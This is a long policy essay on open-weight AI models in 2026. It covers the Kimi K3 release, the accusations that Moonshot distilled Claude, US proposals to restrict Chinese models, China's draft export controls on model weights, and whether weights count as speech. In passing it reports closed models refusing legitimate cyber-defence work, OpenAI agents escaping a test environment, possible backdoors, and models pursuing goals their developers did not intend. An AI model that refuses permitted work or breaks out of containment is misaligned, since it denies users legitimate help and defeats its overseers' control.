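Once an open model that exceeds a limit on absolute risk has been released, attackers can keep using it, so blocking the next model of similar ability achieves little. The limit can prevent most harm when it stops the first such model, which means testers have to recognise that model before its developer publishes the weights. AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that they can assess a model's hacking ability in about a week. Governments have published far less about what the open models of 2026 can do in biology, and AISI cautions against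 drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

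## The dispute over Kimi K3

The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 could report on its capabilities, but they could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing it. Meanwhile, US officials were considering targeting the American companies that might use it. By the end of the month, much of the US technology industry had taken sides.

### The model and the accusation of distillation

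Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, for each token. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it came third on one widely used index of model quality, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions.

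Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July under a modified MIT licence, along with a technical report and some of its training software, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He also said the company had used Nvidia's most advanced chips in Thailand, probably for training. He called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

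The dates leave little time for the distillation Kratsios described. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch, and the Commerce Department's order kept it offline for 18 of those days. Moonshot would have had about 19 days to collect Fable's answers and train on them. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, but this is only a rumour. Distillation is still possible in such a short time, because a developer can add another model's answers late in training, after the long first stage.

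The evidence that Moonshot used Claude models of some kind is somewhat better. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training data that contained many Claude conversations from the internet could also cause this. Anthropic had also said in February that Moonshot collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts.

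None of this establishes how much distilling Claude contributed to K3. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture and denies that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Lambert thinks distillation contributed little, if anything. Other researchers objected that there was no evidence for the US claims, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The answer matters for policy because stricter account checks at American companies could slow Moonshot's next model if it depends heavily on distillation, but would achieve much less if Moonshot relies mostly on its own engineering.

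### The restrictions under discussion

The Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese open models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from that year:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.
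- Two security offices considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order allowing companies to host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce drafted rules based on its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all four.

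K3 revived the discussion. Hours after Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies whose distillation amounted to theft or add them to the Entity List. Citing the New York Times, The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

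### The July letter

Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

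Much of the signatories' case is economic. They argue that a university or start-up can build on an open model without paying to train one or buying the most expensive model for every task, and that competition between models spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices. They also cite the control customers gain over their data and models.

They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that outside researchers can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". Their position on distillation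 is nearly the same as Kratsios's. They consider the technique normal and think targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying.

Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Software companies such as Box and ServiceNow can buy AI more cheaply when developers compete. Meta and Mistral publish their own models. OpenAI and Google have less obvious reasons to sign because both rely on selling closed models, but the letter does not commit them to publish anything. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

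### Amodei's answer

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a company post on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so this danger does not depend on whether Chinese companies publish weights or American businesses use them. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their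 developers did not intend. He argues that open weights may make these last two dangers worse because nobody can easily monitor or withdraw the weights.

Amodei supports three measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and stop smuggling, since China cannot make enough chips to overtake American developers. The United States should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a laboratory get more capability out of the chips it has. And every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He acknowledges that the tests would be effective only if they were global. He hopes China would take part at least in preventing biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too.

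All three measures would also help Anthropic's business. The company sells access to closed models and may soon go public at a valuation of about a trillion dollars. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action on distillation protects its product. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily satisfy. The exemption for less capable models answers much of this accusation, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it. The accusation is stronger in the case of a competitor such as Moonshot, which develops frontier models with far less money.

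### Whether openness helps defenders more

The signatories have a practical argument about cybersecurity. Closed providers often block requests about attacks, as Hugging Face found while investigating its break-in. Lambert warns that if the United States restricted open models, American defenders would have only models that refuse much of this work, while foreign attackers would use Chinese models without such limits. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive for protecting billions of devices, whereas a small local model could check each one for phishing and suspicious activity.

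Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily help attackers more. CrowdStrike, one of the letter's first 25 signatories, has itself found hackers using DeepSeek's model. Defenders have one large advantage, because a software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer. But a hospital that takes months to install updates stays exposed until it does. Giving verified defenders access to closed models would also meet some of their needs. Whether open weights help on balance probably depends on how quickly ordinary organisations can repair their systems, and the letter contains no evidence about that.

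Biology is different because defenders cannot send everyone a fix overnight. Amodei fears that a future model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. His best-case example of a response, the US government's accelerated COVID-19 vaccine programme, took far longer. Giving more laboratories the same model would speed up some research, but a vaccine would still have to be tested, manufactured and distributed.

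The letter does not mention biology. Its signatories could reply that instructions alone do not produce a virus and that Amodei is describing a capability nobody has demonstrated in K3. Developers might also be able to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of an open model, as the experiments with filtered training data suggest. These replies justify testing before a ban, but they do not support the signatories' general confidence, based on experience with software, that openness favours defenders.

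### Releases that nobody can undo

Both sides agree that a developer cannot recall published weights, but they disagree about how much this should count against publishing them. The signatories point out that closed models fail too, and Stout adds that OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test environment. He thinks closed laboratories should fix their security before asking governments to restrict anyone else.

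His criticism of OpenAI is fair but is a weak argument for irreversible release. OpenAI was able to restrict access to its research model after the Hugging Face intrusion. If thieves had stolen the weights, the company would have been in much the same position as a developer that publishes them. That risk is a reason for strict security at closed laboratories as well.

Lambert offers a better defence of the current practice. Like AISI, he sees the lag between closed and open models as time for society to prepare. He thinks that publishing even Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm in July 2026, but that an open model clearly ahead of all others would be a serious risk. He argues that open models will eventually reach the same abilities regardless of the law, so heavy regulation would only delay them and might persuade people that they no longer need to prepare.

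A delay can still be valuable if people use it. Lambert himself calls nine months "a very short timeline", and a hospital replacing old equipment or a government building up vaccine capacity could need longer. His defence also assumes that somebody is measuring each new model carefully enough to notice when the lag has disappeared. Nobody is obliged to keep the best open model behind the best closed one, and K3 came closer to catching up than its predecessors did.

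### Who controls capable AI

Sacks says the leading closed laboratories already form a duopoly in revenue from AI models and want the government to eliminate their open competitors. The June order against Anthropic also gave customers a reason to worry about closed models, because an open model running on a business's own machines would have kept working. Lambert adds that any one company is likely to make mistakes in controlling such an important technology, so he would rather have more people influence it.

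Open weights spread this control less widely than the letter suggests. K3's files are too large for ordinary computers, so most users will still pay a cloud company, which will probably have bought its chips from Nvidia. Users can at least choose between hosts, whereas with a closed model they also need the developer's permission.

Safety advocates can answer that some concentration is useful, because a government can inspect five companies but not thousands of anonymous people with copies of a model. Concentrated private power and widespread access to dangerous capabilities are both problems, and a policy that reduces one can make the other worse. Open weights seem a good remedy for concentration when a model is safe enough to spread. For a model that could help to kill many people, competition law and public supervision would address concentration without giving everyone the capability.

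### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, who earlier joined Ramakrishnan in arguing for rules on large AI companies, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. After K3's launch, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. If customers can get a similar model almost free a few months later, the company that spent billions on the original earns less. It has less profit to spend on the next model, and investors have less reason to help fund that model.

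A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month after running costs, until a free equivalent appears and its sales stop. Then

- with a lead of nine months, it earns $9 billion and makes a profit of $3 billion;
- with a lead of four months, it earns $4 billion and loses $2 billion.

Stout replies that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are very valuable and that free models will destroy the investment in them. Stout argues that customers who still want the frontier model will keep paying for it, and that if they switch, its extra ability was not worth the price. But as the example shows, a laboratory can lose money on a model that customers value highly from the first day, because it may be able to charge for that value only briefly.

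Stout's evidence from other software is more persuasive. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built large cloud computing and mobile phone businesses on top of it. An AI developer could similarly earn money from applications and services. Sales also continue after an open model appears, because hosting a free model costs money and many customers will stay with a supplier they know. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of business requests. If the other 5 per cent are difficult and valuable enough, revenue from them could still fund much research.

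Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument but welcomes the result. He expects lower profits to slow progress on the most advanced models somewhat, while cheap models spread useful AI through the rest of the economy and give society more time to deal with new capabilities. A safety advocate who wants slower progress at the frontier might count this in favour of open weights. But if safety research is expensive and closed laboratories pay for much of it, lower profits could also reduce that research.

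Ball also predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, he called this future "a dystopian hellscape". This prediction does not follow from his argument about investment. Stout points out that private companies and volunteers already supply a lot of free software, and a government could respond to lower investment in many ways without running the industry.

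### Dependence on Chinese models

American businesses already use Chinese models widely. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, says that Airbnb's customer service runs on Alibaba's Qwen, that the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, and that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate Chinese models' share of the market, because large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can buy from those companies directly.

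Critics in Washington fear that China is making American companies dependent on its models. They also worry about backdoors, hidden behaviour that somebody could trigger later. Dependence is less of a worry with open weights than with a hosted service, because an American company can keep running the K3 files on its own computers even if Moonshot closes, and its data need not go to China. But if Moonshot keeps its next model private, the company will have to pay for access, switch suppliers or fall behind. The worry about backdoors is harder to dismiss, because users cannot tell everything a model might do from its weights.

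Stout considers the claim that China is "dumping" free models below cost. A company that dumps products usually hopes to raise its prices after driving out competitors, but he doubts that a laboratory giving its models away could recover its losses. Lambert sees a possible way to do so, because Chinese planners may want widespread adoption now and profits later, as with cars and solar panels. A laboratory could publish models until customers were used to them and then charge for better ones. Competing open models would limit what it could charge, and American companies publish some, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Axios describes the powerful American alternatives as limited compared with the cheaper Chinese models.

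### Whom a ban would bind

A ban on American firms using Chinese models would bind companies that obey the law and are easy to find. Airbnb would have to replace Qwen, and an American cloud company might have to stop offering K3. A firm that had fine-tuned K3 would need to know whether the ban covered modified versions. The ban would not bind the Chinese army, a foreign competitor, or a criminal group with its own copy. Amodei opposes the ban partly for this reason. People who plan attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", he writes, so the ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger.

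A cloud ban would stop a criminal from renting K3 from an American host, but not from a foreign one. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

The government might also lack the legal power to impose a ban. Stout notes that the Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a listed company but does not stop them from downloading its public files. The exemption for published software would also limit export rules. The main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The administration would have a stronger legal basis for rules on government purchases, payments or hosting services.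 Such rules could make Chinese models unattractive to large companies, as Axios' sources expect, even if the files stayed legal to download.

### Tests, staged releases and subsidies

The measures under discussion affect different people.

| Measure | An American business using K3 | An attacker with a copy of K3 | A future Chinese open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US firms | Must switch models | No effect | Loses US business users, but the laboratory can still publish it |
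| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Must say that it uses K3 | No effect | May lose some US users |
| Tests before publication | No effect if the rule covers only new models | No effect | Testers may find a danger in time, if the laboratory or China cooperates |
| Staged release | No effect | No effect | Defenders get early access, if the laboratory agrees |
| Action on distillation | No effect | No effect | May be weaker or arrive later |
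| Chip controls | No effect | No effect | May be weaker or arrive later |
| Subsidies for US open models | Gets more alternatives | May get another model to misuse | Faces more competition |

Of these measures, only testing before publication is designed to find out whether a particular model is dangerous while its developer can still hold it back. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* and MacCarthy both support making access to the American market depend on such tests. The week-long assessment of K3 suggests that these tests are practical, at least for hacking capabilities.

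Amodei believes that mandatory testing is close to a consensus, but the letter gives reason for doubt. Its signatories support rigorous testing and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A harm from published weights may become real only when it is too late to withdraw them. If K3 had failed its tests, an American rule could have kept it off American cloud services but could not have stopped Moonshot from uploading it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that restrictions on access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

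Staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, burdens users less than a ban because they only have to wait for the weights. Moonshot also offered K3 as a hosted service first, though it announced in advance when it would publish the weights. A fixed date gives defenders time to prepare. If the stages are also meant to prevent harm, the developer has to be willing to cancel the release of the weights when something goes wrong, and a voluntary arrangement doesn't guarantee that. A legal waiting period would give testers more time, but it would leave the developer's customers with an older model while competitors elsewhere moved ahead.

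Subsidies address the worry about dependence best. If the government pays for computing power and shared training data, as the letter proposes, American developers can offer businesses an alternative to K3 without anyone having to ban it. Subsidies alone don't prevent misuse, since an American model is as hard to recall as a Chinese one. But the government could attach conditions to the money, such as requiring recipients to test their models before publishing them, and it would have more influence over these developers than over Moonshot.

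### What the United States adopted by December

After the industry protested, the administration postponed direct action against Chinese open models and focused on making American ones more competitive, according to The Decoder. It also left open models out of the voluntary testing framework it gave companies in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for K3 or Qwen.

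By 18 November, officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models, according to NDTV. They were discussing a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

Instead, the government issued rules on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules took effect three days later and cover certain data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already providing it need permission from the Commerce Department, decided case by case, to continue after 17 February 2027. Commerce also put Megaspeed, a company it suspects of diverting chips to China, on the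 Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Megaspeed supplies computing power and does not make AI models.

American developers have mostly dealt with distillation themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards that prevent users from altering a conversation's history to extract a model's reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai.

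By December, the United States had adopted much of Amodei's first proposal, and companies were acting on his second without a new law against distillation. Congress had not required safety tests for open or closed models.

The chip rules could delay future models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He thinks the move to Chinese-made chips could make China's developers less vulnerable to such controls in the longer term.

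## Export controls on model weights in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would require a licence to send the weights of the largest models abroad, even by publishing them. At the time, officials in Washington were arguing over whether American companies should use Chinese models. The United States briefly adopted a rule on exporting weights in 2025, but it did not cover published weights, and American courts might not accept a rule that did.

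### What Announcement No. 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans and a much longer list of those it restricts, according to CSET's translation of the July 2025 edition. In recent years the government has mostly added technologies in which China leads world production, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

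The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence. The banned group includes certain technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category under Chinese law. It also includes the more capable AI agents if their makers intend them mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems.

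The restricted group matters most for open-weight models. A developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code or training methods if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

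The computing threshold matches California's, but no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The parameter test catches models that the computing test misses, because Chinese laboratories save computation by using only a small part of a large model for each token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3, but uses 100 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training takes

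6 × (10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is less than a fifth of the computing threshold, although the model is well above the threshold for size. Epoch AI knew of four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion, so the test will cover more of them unless the ministries raise it. A laboratory could also avoid it by designing a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion.

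The ranking test is much harder to apply. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no organisation whose ranking counts. A cheap and popular model might therefore need a licence even if many others are more capable. A developer that publishes a model's weights on the day it launches also cannot know how the model will rank. Moonshot would have had less trouble, because it offered K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before publishing the weights.

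### How the thresholds combine with training data

Press accounts disagree about whether the restriction covers only models trained on sensitive data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes it as covering models that were trained on "important data" and have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes models trained on such data and models that meet a technical threshold as separate groups. China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

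Shivam's account is very probably right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal go through the draft's control criteria and treat training data and technical capability as independent grounds for control, as does National Law Review (2026). On their reading, a model the size of K3 needs a licence even if its developer trained it only on public web pages, and a small model trained on confidential data about power stations may need one too. On the Straits Times' reading, neither would need one, unless the small model also reached the top ten.

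A developer that has used important data can avoid the restriction based on data if the important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, have not substantially improved core research capabilities in the field concerned, and do not reappear in the model's answers. The developer must also take the necessary security measures. If the share is counted in tokens, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. Data that the public can lawfully obtain do not trigger the restriction. A model that meets one of the three technical tests is restricted even if one of these exceptions applies.

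Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this restriction can apply even if the training data never leave China. A company that sends only the weights to a foreign customer may still be exporting a controlled model.

### A successor to Kimi K3

If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 with the same number of weights and used neither core nor important data, the weights would be restricted because the model would exceed 2 trillion parameters. Their treatment would depend on what Moonshot did with them, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

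| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Runs the model in China and sells access abroad through an API | No technology-export licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign cloud company or customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Installs a "lightweight" version on users' devices abroad | No licence, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
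| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export with a proposed automatic licence |
| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. An API customer receives answers, not the weights, so no restricted technology moves. If Moonshot copies the weights to a data centre in Singapore, that counts as a move, even if Moonshot owns the data centre and its customers still use only an API.

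K3 is outside the proposed controls because they exclude public technology and Moonshot published its weights in July. The exclusion would not cover the first release of K3's successor, as National Law Review points out. It is less clear whether the controls would apply to a Chinese company that fine-tunes K3 and sells the new weights abroad, since the original weights are public but the company's changes are not.

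The draft would make it easier to give the successor's weights to everyone than to one foreign customer. To supply one customer, Moonshot would normally need a letter of intent from the authorities before serious negotiations, and then an export licence. If it published the weights, it could expect an automatic licence, and that customer could download them. The difference makes sense if the main purpose is to support open-source development while supervising private transfers to competitors. It is hard to justify as protection against attackers, who can also download a public model.

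### The registration duty

The licensing rules are still a proposal, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The duty covers exports that had begun but were not complete, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the cases that require registration: a transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for use abroad, a change that puts the technology under a foreign owner or controller, and any other case the commerce ministry specifies. The exporter must report its own identity and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

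A company that publishes weights grants people abroad permission to use them but cannot name those users in advance. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. At least two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, appear to have registered such releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October report, from an account run by China's state broadcaster, that both had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

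Companies register by submitting a filing and do not need official approval, and less than a week had passed since the announcement. The broadcaster's report is therefore good evidence that the duty did not stop these companies, but not evidence of whether others postponed a release because they were unsure how to register. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, which may be difficult because the top-ten ranking is a vague test.

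Comments closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries did not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty continued and the licence requirements remained a draft. Chinese organisations kept publishing weights. At the end of November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported on an open-weight model that China Telecom had trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the proposed threshold, and uses 17 billion of them at a time. With that many active parameters, it would need almost a quadrillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Its release therefore does not show how officials would treat a successor to K3.

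### A brake on open release or a reserve power

The ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep technology that could attack infrastructure, defence or government systems away from hostile groups, and to encourage open-source development. According to the state-run Global Times' English article *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, automatic licensing would let companies export technology in the favoured categories once they registered the exports. The ministry also says that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the revision does not target any country.

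Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and that China was protecting industries in which it has a growing lead. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. In its view, officials are using registration to collect data before they decide what to license. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the government required registration while the draft was still open for comment.

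The draft could already explain some of the caution that Ding and Anderson found among Chinese developers, though Alibaba, which withheld its latest Qwen weights, may just want to sell access. Tencent's and Moonshot's cuts to their models' hacking ability are easier to connect with the draft, because no automatic licence would be available for prohibited malicious-code technology. A developer whose general-purpose model writes working attack code might rather weaken that ability than argue about whether the entry applies. ChinaTalk expects a different effect on very large models. Since weights that are already public will be excluded, laboratories have a reason to publish before the rules become final.

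The evidence so far suggests that officials would license most open releases automatically and keep a legal basis for stopping individual ones, rather than restrict open release generally. How readily they could stop a release depends on who qualifies for an automatic licence and how long it takes, which the ministry has not yet defined. If officials can attach conditions or leave an application waiting, they can slow open release without changing the catalogue.

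The ministry's explanation also does not make an automatic licence depend on a safety test. Unless the final rules add one, a developer could receive permission to publish before anyone outside the company had measured what the model can do. But a licence requirement would let the government demand such a test while the weights are still private. American lawmakers who want China to join a system of testing before release could therefore ask it to use this procedure rather than create a new one.

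### The American rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, contained the first American export control written for model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. It did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with its main requirements.

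SHINE's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the US controls on chips and "model parameters" at the time as an abuse of national security and a violation of trade rules. In October 2026 the ministry cited export controls in other major economies as a precedent for its own. The two positions are not entirely inconsistent, because the ministry had specifically criticised the American rule for reaching companies in third countries. But its own draft now controls model weights, despite its earlier objection to US controls on them.

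Suppose an American and a Chinese company each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If they send the weights privately to a customer in Brazil, the American company would generally have needed a licence under the 2025 rule, and the Chinese company would need one under the draft. If they offer only an API from servers at home, neither control on weights applies. If they publish the weights, the American company would have needed no licence, while the Chinese company would still need one, which is supposed to be granted automatically.

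The American exemption let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model, which the intended customer and everyone else could then download. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid an application, so the rule could still have restrained private sales and made theft harder to conceal, though not stopped a company that wanted to publish anyway. The Biden administration chose to accept this limit, and its successor removed the control on closed weights as well. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to rely on other powers.

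### What export controls can reach after publication

A licence requirement achieves little once a model's weights are public, but governments can still control some of the other things a user or competitor needs.

One target of export controls is unpublished knowledge. A competitor that has downloaded K3 would still gain from the full training code, the data and the checkpoints. China's draft covers private checkpoints and methods for training or running a model efficiently, and its exclusion for public technology applies only to what a company has published. A government that regrets an open release can also require an export license for the next model while it is still private.

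Governments can also restrict hardware. A foreign army needs a great many chips to run thousands of copies of a model as large as K3. The chip rules that the United States adopted in November apply regardless of whose model the chips run. They would do much less to stop a small group that can rent a few machines for a single attack.

Governments can also control what their own citizens do. American rules already require US persons to get a licence before they support certain weapons programmes or the military intelligence services of some countries, even when the technology involved is not controlled. An American engineer without a licence could therefore break the law by helping such a service fine-tune a model that anyone may download. These rules work best against companies and professionals with something to lose, and they give officials no way to find an anonymous attacker who needs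 no help.

After a model's weights are published, export controls can still slow a state's large-scale use of the model and its work on the next one. They do little to stop a few people with their own copy from committing theft, fraud or a biological attack. To prevent these, a government would have to restrict publication, and in the United States that could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press.

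### Whether model weights are speech

American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. The government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

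*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The government let him export a printed book containing the same code but required a licence for the electronic version. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate although much of the public cannot read it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules. They explained that because code also makes a computer do things, the government may regulate it under a less demanding test than it would face for banning a book.

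A developer could argue that published weights deserve the same protection. Researchers publish them to share results, and other researchers study them to learn how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request. Developers also choose what information a model should contain and how it should answer. A rule against uploading the weights would stop this exchange, and it would apply even to a scientist who intended the model only for research.

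The government's best reply is that nobody writes or reads weights the way programmers write and read source code. A researcher needs special tools to learn anything from a file of 2.8 trillion numbers, and even then understands only fragments. The *Bernstein* panel limited its decision to source code and left open whether the machine-readable version of a program is speech. Most people download a model to run it, so on this view a rule against publishing dangerous weights regulates a tool, much as a rule on selling lock picks does, and any effect on the exchange of ideas is incidental.

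The reply is strong for the weights but weaker for the technical reports and source code that developers often publish with them, which are clearly closer to speech. A careful rule would exempt those. Courts could also avoid deciding whether publishing weights is protected speech by assuming that it has some protection and then asking whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

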